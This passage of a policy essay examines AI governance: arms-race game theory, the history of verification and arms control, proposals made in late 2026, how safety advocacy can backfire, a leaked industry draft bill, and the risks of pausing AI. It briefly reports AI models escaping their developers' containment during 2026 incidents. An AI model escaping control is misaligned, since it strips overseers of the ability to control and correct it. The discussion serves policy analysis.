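In the assurance problem, each country wants to stop if its rival does. Neither would gain by cheating, but each might still race for fear that the other will race. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, and the scores are treated as amounts, stopping is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Stopping is better when *p* is more than one half.

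A government's view of the danger can decide which problem it faces. Suppose, for illustration, that winning alone is worth 10 to a government, stopping together is worth 6, and a catastrophe costs it 20. If the winner has a probability *q* of losing control of its AI, then racing against a rival that has stopped is worth

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*.

This is less than 6 once *q* is above about 13%. Advocates who persuaded a government that the danger was greater than that would remove its reason to cheat, but they would have to persuade both governments. If Washington put the danger at 20% and Beijing at 2%, Beijing would still gain by cheating, and the agreement would need inspections and penalties to survive.

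### Why arms control is rare

Good enough inspections could solve either problem, because a country that expected to be caught would have little reason to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries seldom agree to such inspections. An inspector who can find forbidden weapons will usually also learn other things, such as where a base is weak or how few shells it has.

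A workable agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the other side would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement, which they call the security requirement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a country can safely allow, the states will not reach an agreement.

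In their model, a country has no reason to arm secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here τ is the chance that monitors detect a country's attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is how much better off the country would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The discount factor δ is how much the country values the next period compared with this one.

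Suppose δ is close to 1, *k* is 1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 60. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitors need a 17% chance of detecting it. If it has a 20% chance of success, they need a 44% chance of detecting it. So the faster a country could build something in secret, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, countries could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

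Some historical cases support this. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships because spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also make, and Britain resisted inspections partly because it didn't want anyone to learn how low its stocks were. In the 1990s Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces mainly because he was afraid of a coup, and the CIA had in fact placed people on the inspection teams. American officials assumed he was hiding weapons.

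The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how rival states can check compliance without exposing secrets about other weapons. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. American officials later devised a sensor for a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

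Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials wrote at the time. These documents are good evidence of what the officials feared, though some officials may have used the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse a treaty they disliked for other reasons.

Large data centres are easy to find, so the United States and China could probably count each other's. But to learn what the chips inside are doing, an inspector would need access to a building that might also hold a company's best algorithms or an army's targeting software. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the further dilemma of governments that want to limit AI's military uses but keep its civilian benefits. Limits on the largest data centres can therefore be verified to some extent, but limits on research are close to unverifiable. A device that reported only the size of a training run would let inspectors check it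 without exposing other secrets, as the sensor did for missiles.

Verification doesn't help if one side doesn't want an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies that countries have reached agreements even when relations were tense. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, during the Vietnam War. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Advocates have more influence over that willingness than over the design of verification sensors.

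### Attempts to control the bomb

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That December, ten of the twelve members of a UN commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

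The studies that Hatz reviews attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. One concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, but by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

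China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946, which should make an equal bargain easier. But if the United States proposed a halt while still restricting China's supply of chips, China could reasonably see the proposal as another Baruch Plan.

Campaigners had more influence in the 1980s. The nuclear freeze movement asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 about a million people rallied in New York, and voters approved freeze referendums in nine states. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. Neither superpower agreed to a freeze.

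The campaign may still have influenced President Reagan. His public remarks are weak evidence because they were inconsistent. He told opponents of nuclear war "I'm with you" in April 1982, but that November he said foreign agents had helped create the movement. A private remark to his secretary of state in 1983 is better evidence. Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

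The freeze movement is harder to credit with the 1987 missile treaty, since it had faded by then. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to the new inspection methods and to a change of mind among Soviet political leaders, who had decided that the army's secrecy was mostly hiding incompetence. The movement probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but it didn't solve the problem of verification. Harrison also gives protest less credit for the later treaties than for Reagan's change of approach.

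Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme without waiting for a rival to do the same. By the late 1950s it could build a bomb, and most Swedes and many leaders of the governing Social Democrats favoured doing so. Women in the party and a new campaign group opposed it, and going ahead might have split the party. The government postponed the decision for years and formally abandoned the programme in 1968, after public opinion had turned against it.

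The case for a Swedish bomb had also weakened. A small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war instead of deterring one, and it would have taken money from the welfare state. Domestic opposition may have mattered most by delaying the decision until these doubts had grown. Sweden shows that a country won't always build a powerful weapon if it can, but Swedish planners expected American help in a war, whereas neither the United States nor China has a stronger country to protect it.

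### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the race argument better than any of the nuclear cases. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The convention then banned all countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

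The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992. A former Soviet official later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

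In the 1990s, countries tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft rules in 2001, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. If that was right, the rules met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, which are that inspections reveal enough to detect cheating but not so much that they endanger the inspected state.

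American restraint on biological weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing them, but it did little harm to American security, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up frontier AI might have no comparable substitute. However, a data centre with 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

### How countries gave up CFCs

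CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and SC Johnson, a large manufacturer, removed CFCs from its products in 1975. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted, but most countries did not.

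These countries acted without waiting for their competitors, and the American ban later helped produce a treaty. In 1986 American chemical companies began to support international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not foreign producers. Scientists had by then discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which made new laws more likely.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries would lose suppliers and customers. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs and to pay some of poorer countries' costs. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every country now belongs.

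Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, and DuPont could expect to sell whatever replaced them. Frontier models, by contrast, are the main business of the companies that train them. Monitoring CFCs was also easy, because anyone can measure the gases in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

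Advocates can't give AI these advantages, but they can follow the same order, seeking domestic law first and an international agreement second. A strict American law would give American developers a reason to want the same rules for their Chinese competitors, as American limits on CFCs did for chemical companies facing foreign competition. Access to advanced chips could reward countries that joined an agreement, though that access becomes less valuable to China each year as its own chip industry develops.

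### The proposals of late 2026

In the last months of 2026, governments and the United Nations made several proposals for controlling AI. None of the texts so far limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France didn't sign, but on November 9 President Macron hosted a separate agreement, the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed it, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies.

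The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the text lists loss of control among the risks. Developers also agreed to have a way of shutting down their models, even during training. But the agreement doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to shut it down. Stanciuc reports that Ségerie's group CeSIA thought the agreement was too weak. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. For now, the companies' signatures matter more than the governments', because most frontier training takes place in the United States and China.

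On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres can't compel countries to agree, and the United States and China can each veto binding resolutions in the council.

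The summit in Barbados where he first made the call also proposed shared pools of AI chips for poorer countries. The pools could win those countries' support for a treaty, as the promise of money did for the Montreal Protocol, but inspectors would have more chips to track.

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The plan, described in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), has four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

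The G20's advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore says that Britain needs the support of both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles.

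The principle that humans must always keep control of AI is uncontroversial. Prime Minister Andy Burnham endorses it, and China's president, Xi Jinping, took much the same message to Trump in September, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. These leaders would find it harder to agree on who may check that the principle is being followed.

China's official position is that the United Nations should lead and that countries must keep AI from getting out of control. Its regulators published a new version of their AI safety framework in mid-September, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But China didn't welcome calls that month from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow development. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts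 toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry responded by complaining of "confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese officials have little reason to support a slowdown if its advocates present it as a way to keep China behind.

China's conduct is harder to interpret. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, although much of the assessment concerns political content. It has not announced any limit on how fast its companies may develop frontier models.

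In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is a sensible place to start because each side can choose what to reveal, but for the same reason it can't show that either side is restraining its AI development.

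In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States is therefore now the more open obstacle to an agreement, but its refusal also lets China support one without having to accept inspections or slow its own companies. An American offer of equal limits, with monitoring that both sides could tolerate, would test whether Xi means it. Until then, a report by either country of a serious accident that foreigners had not already discovered would be better evidence of its willingness to cooperate than another speech.

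## How advocacy backfires

Advocacy backfires when it raises the risk it was meant to lower. When Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of "confrontation". Their call backfired if it made Chinese officials less willing to accept limits.

Advocacy backfires when it increases the harm it was meant to prevent. A campaign that changes nothing has failed but not backfired, and a harm of a different kind is a side effect. The air pollution deaths that followed Germany's nuclear exit were a side effect for campaigners who wanted to prevent a reactor accident. For any who wanted to protect public health in general, the exit probably backfired.

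A campaign can do some harm and still do more good. It backfires overall only if the harm exceeds the benefit, not counting harm that would have happened anyway.

### Warnings that recruited builders

Some critics think that people who warned about AI helped to start the companies they now want to restrain.

1. The warnings persuaded some talented and wealthy people that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously.
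2. Some of them decided to build it, because they expected somebody less careful to do so otherwise.
3. Their companies brought advanced AI sooner, or made the competition fiercer.
4. Less time and more competition raise the risk.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. In 2010 DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name, and Thiel became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, also invested, though he pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

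In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop its development, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk launched OpenAI that December. The email is better evidence of his reasoning than anything he said later, because he wrote it privately, before he had a company to defend.

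Even a meeting about safety may have increased competition between AI developers. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes his account of a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed its rival, OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, felt double-crossed. In 2021 several OpenAI employees who were worried about safety left to found Anthropic, a third competitor.

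The third step is harder to establish. Large technology companies were already hiring experts in neural networks by 2013. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes how Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders bid against one another for DeepMind in 2014, before it had achieved anything of note. Google paid $650 million. Three years later, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Google kept its chatbots from the public until OpenAI's success with ChatGPT forced it to compete. The founders who had heard the warnings probably brought the race forward by a few years at most, since computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Anyone who thinks alignment needs more time would still consider that a serious loss. But these companies have also employed many of the people who work on alignment.

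Altman's email also shows that he was responding both to the warning and to his own belief that nobody could stop AI. Campaigners who argue that a halt is possible therefore give people like him less reason to build. In any case, few investors in 2026 still need convincing that AI is important. Governments are a bigger concern, because an official who learns that superintelligence could dominate the world may want their own country to have it first.

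### The industry organises

Amodei recalled in December 2026 that the large companies hated SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, far more than they hate legislation in general. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, he had expected a veto unless at least one of them was "at least neutral". The opposition later gained a permanent organisation. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Leading the Future launched eleven months after the veto, followed by Innovation Council Action, a group with the same aims.

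If campaigners had asked only for disclosure in 2024, California might have had a law like SB 53 a year earlier. Pursuing SB 1047 probably delayed such a law by a year at most, and may not have delayed it at all. Without the veto, Newsom would have had no reason to appoint the experts whose report shaped SB 53, and companies might have fought a disclosure bill as hard as they fought SB 1047.

SB 1047 also only partly explains the super PACs. Leading the Future appeared less than two months after the Senate refused to override state AI laws. By then state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, many of them about deepfakes, hiring and other matters that had little to do with extinction. The crypto industry had shown how to use a super PAC, so AI investors would probably have copied it even without SB 1047. Safety advocacy had more influence on whom the super PACs attacked.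 Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act.

The fight over SB 1047 also divided the industry. Anthropic came round to the amended bill, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* reports that it was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Anthropic later funded the side that favored regulation in the midterms. By then, industry money had become a liability for some of the candidates who received it. The industry's opposition weakened New York's RAISE Act and may have frightened legislators for a year or more, but it did not prevent the stronger bills of late 2026.

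### Becoming a party issue

Climate change is the usual example of an issue that stalled after the parties divided over it. In 1997, Gallup found a gap of only a few percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on whether global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 points.

Concern about AI has become less partisan. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI, by 54% to 36%, but that gap may have more to do with who was president than with AI.

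These surveys came before an election in which Democrats ran many more advertisements against technology companies than in the past, so a partisan gap may have opened since. Even so, in September 2026 few Americans preferred either party on the question of which handles AI better.

Politicians look more divided than voters. The best-known supporters of a ban on superintelligence, Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, are on the left. On the right, David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would suit it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, said Amodei's latest proposals had met a "chilly reception". Some of this hostility is towards Anthropic rather than safety rules, which Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters have also demanded.

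Campaigners can make a split between the parties more likely by recruiting mainly from one of them. A split would hurt campaigners most in the Senate, where Democrats still need Republican votes. A law that only one party supports is also easier to repeal. Public First funds candidates from both parties, which is a reasonable precaution even though most of the Republicans it funded lost.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

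In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. If it happens in AI, companies will write the laws that campaigners created the demand for. Large companies could support rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or the whole industry could support rules too weak to restrain anyone.

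On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block one, and no other agency could have suspended a model.

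Safety groups had four main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
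- The draft would have overridden the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.
- The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules.

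Hashim, who reports most of these objections, also thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that does AI research.

The draft fits the second kind of capture better than the first. Cheap audits would not burden a small company much, whereas the court requirement would protect every developer from the government. Anthropic had particular reason to want that protection because four months earlier the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models within hours. A company can reasonably want protection from arbitrary orders, but this draft would have made justified orders difficult too.

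Anthropic's defence of its draft AI safety bill has changed. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said it had put its ideas into legislative language for a few offices that asked, and admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. In December Amodei said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement.

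In a post translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), Amodei also listed what Anthropic would support from then on: mandatory tests, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to delay or block dangerous models. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. These proposals are close to the draft SAFE bill, so Anthropic's lobbying on it will be a good test of whether he means what he wrote.

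So far the draft has not displaced a stronger law. The FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would have overridden the same state laws, but Trahan's revised version would leave stricter ones in place, as would MONITOR and SAFE. However, the safety groups could object only because somebody leaked the text, and a company's private suggestions usually don't become public.

### Laws that do too little

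Even a law that no company captured can do harm if it persuades people that the problem is solved. In climate policy experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people who could choose a mild nudge towards green electricity were less likely to support a carbon tax. The effect weakened when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve. The participants were not legislators, but the result suggests that campaigners should be frank about how modest a bill is.

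California's SB 53 may have given some employees false reassurance. Its supporters advertised protection for whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might speak up about a danger and then discover that the law does not cover her.

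A weak law can also last a long time. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the American market without new tests, and it required regulators to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. In 1991 a federal court used that requirement to strike down most of a ban on asbestos. Regulators then largely gave up on banning existing chemicals under the act, and Congress did not fix it until 2016. Anthropic's draft could have had a similar effect, because it also made officials justify a restriction to a court that had to weigh the restriction's cost.

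The opposite claim is that small laws lead to larger ones, because they create expertise and get companies used to complying. The first American law on air pollution, in 1955, did little more than pay for research. Congress strengthened the law several times before passing the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set national limits.

Both patterns have appeared in AI. New York cut its RAISE Act down to roughly what California had already accepted in SB 53, so SB 53 probably weakened New York's law. But Illinois then went further than California. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass the Illinois law, and that after SB 53 it promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. There is little sign yet that SB 53 has exhausted interest in regulation, though the incidents of 2026 would have revived that interest anyway.

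### The jump after a pause

The researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that halting AI development could make its eventual progress more dangerous.

1. During a pause, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better algorithms, but nobody may train a more capable model.
2. When the pause ends, developers use all of these gains at once. People in the field call the unused capacity a compute overhang.
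3. The next model is therefore far more capable than the last, and researchers have had no models in between to learn from.
4. Sudden jumps like this account for almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose that computing power and algorithms together normally improve by a factor *g* each year, and that developers store up gains at a rate of *s* a year during the pause. After *T* years the stored gains are *s*^*T*, which equals

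*T* × ln *s* / ln *g*

years of normal progress. The table assumes a two-year pause. Normally, computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so *g* is 12. The other rates are illustrative.

| What continues during the pause | *s* | Jump when it ends | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction and research, at full speed | 4 × 3 = 12 | 24 months of progress | None |
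| Better chips at the same total cost, and research at full speed | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 | 14 months | 10 months |
| Better chips at the same total cost, and slower research | 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 | 7 months | 17 months |
| Neither | 1 | None | 24 months |

The first row should worry campaigners most. If a rule limits only the largest training runs while companies keep building data centres to serve customers, AI capabilities could jump sharply when the rule ends, leaving no lasting delay. After the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested, the jump would have been at most six months of progress.

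MIRI's treaty would avoid most of the problem by restricting chips and research as well as training. Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising a limit on capability in steps, as Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026. Investors would probably build fewer data centres if nobody could use them to train better models.

These replies depend on governments enforcing much more than a halt to training, and Belrose thought a global pause highly unlikely. When a commenter defended a halt as a stopgap until stronger international rules arrived, Belrose answered that those rules might never come.

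Other opponents of a pause worry that governments would foresee the jump and never dare to lift the restrictions. This objection partly cancels Belrose's, because the jump would happen only if the pause ended.

The disagreement is mainly about the fourth step. If the main danger is that people will be surprised, gradual progress is valuable. The incidents of 2026 support this view, since OpenAI improved its containment after the escape of models that were not yet catastrophic. MIRI, however, thinks any superintelligence built before somebody solves alignment would be fatal, however gradually it arrived. On that view, a longer wait is worth a larger jump in capabilities if researchers use the time well. Progress can also be abrupt without a pause, as when Mythos shocked officials although nobody had stopped training.

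Automating AI research makes the design of a pause more important. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. If existing models could keep searching for better algorithms during a pause, improvements might accumulate much faster than the table assumes.

### When deregulation backfired

Opponents of regulation can also undermine their own goals. Technology investors who thought President Biden's safety policies would crush innovation gave heavily to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and when Mythos alarmed his officials in 2026, they improvised, most drastically with export controls on Anthropic.

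That June, executives at frontier companies told Politico that this was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Paul Lekas, whose trade group represents some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". According to PYMNTS, others were reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. An adviser who works with frontier developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

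The executives had an interest in exaggerating the damage, and the tightest restrictions ended within weeks. Deregulation was only part of the cause. Biden's order did not create a licensing system, so his officials, too, might have turned to export controls if a model like Mythos had frightened them. Anthropic, the company that suffered most, had not campaigned for deregulation.

The industry's regret was mostly about unpredictability, and it did not make every company welcome strict rules. Leading the Future was still spending money to defeat Bores that month. But a company that fears another 90-minute ultimatum has a reason to accept a law that specifies who may stop a model and on what grounds. Anthropic's draft attempted this, and it shows how high a company may try to set the threshold for stopping a model.

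## Conditions that separate successes from failures

Campaigners have stopped some technologies and barely slowed others, and several researchers have tried to explain the difference. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of people delaying or abandoning a technology, though many still need checking. He describes some in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, the physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

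Some of his explanations are doubtful. He says early electric cars lost out in America because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered at least as much.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied weapons. They argue that restraint works when governments want it and can also carry it out. Their work, Maas's and the cases in earlier sections suggest eight conditions:

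- The technology is at an early stage. Few companies, workers or generals depend on it yet, so giving it up costs little. But governments may hesitate to give up something whose value they don't know.
- There are few producers. Every additional one is another that can refuse or cheat.
- An affordable substitute exists, so that users keep most of the benefit.
- Officials see little military value in it. Scharre and Lamberth cite two earlier reviews of arms control, by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, which both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.
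- The harm is visible. People respond more strongly to an injury they can see or imagine than to a forecast.
- Campaigners have allies in power, because somebody has to cast the vote or refuse the permit.
- Campaigners make a single clear demand, so that everyone can recognise a breach. Governments have mostly kept to bans on poison gas, but rules about when submarines could attack merchant ships collapsed in wartime.
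- Others can check compliance. If they can't, each side may cheat because it assumes the other is cheating.

### Two geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Harvard researchers designed an experiment called SCoPEx to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation was to launch the first flight in June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. That flight would have tested only the equipment, such as steering and power, according to the company's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (March 2021).

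The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups had written to Harvard's advisory committee in February. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. On March 31 the company called off the flight "under pressure from indigenous people and environmental groups" (Goering 2021). The advisory committee also wanted the public in Sweden consulted first, and the Keutsch Group, the Harvard team running the experiment, supported the delay.

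The experiment itself ended three years later. *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement by Shaw and Stock, says the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. Frank Keutsch, who led the team, dropped the project in March 2024. The statement gives no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to the opposition. That explanation fits the events of 2021 well, but it is less clear why the researchers never tried again elsewhere. Harvard continued its other research on solar geoengineering.

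In Britain, the SPICE project planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up and spray it out. Environmental groups objected, and the funders postponed the test in autumn 2011. Matthew Watson, who led the project, cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application filed by two people connected with the project. Most of the team had learned about the application late. It created a possible conflict of interest in research meant to serve the public, and it helps explain why Harrison gave protest less credit for ending SPICE than for ending SCoPEx.

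Neither test would have hurt anyone, so campaigns can succeed without visible harm. Both teams were small, had nothing to sell and needed the cooperation of an institution that cared about its reputation. The start-up Make Sunsets didn't need such an institution. In 2022 its founder released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. The Mexican government then announced a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Gernot Wagner, an economist who helped set up Harvard's geoengineering programme, said that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Wagner is defending his own field, but the Make Sunsets case supports his point, since campaigners can most easily stop the people who ask for permission.

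### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

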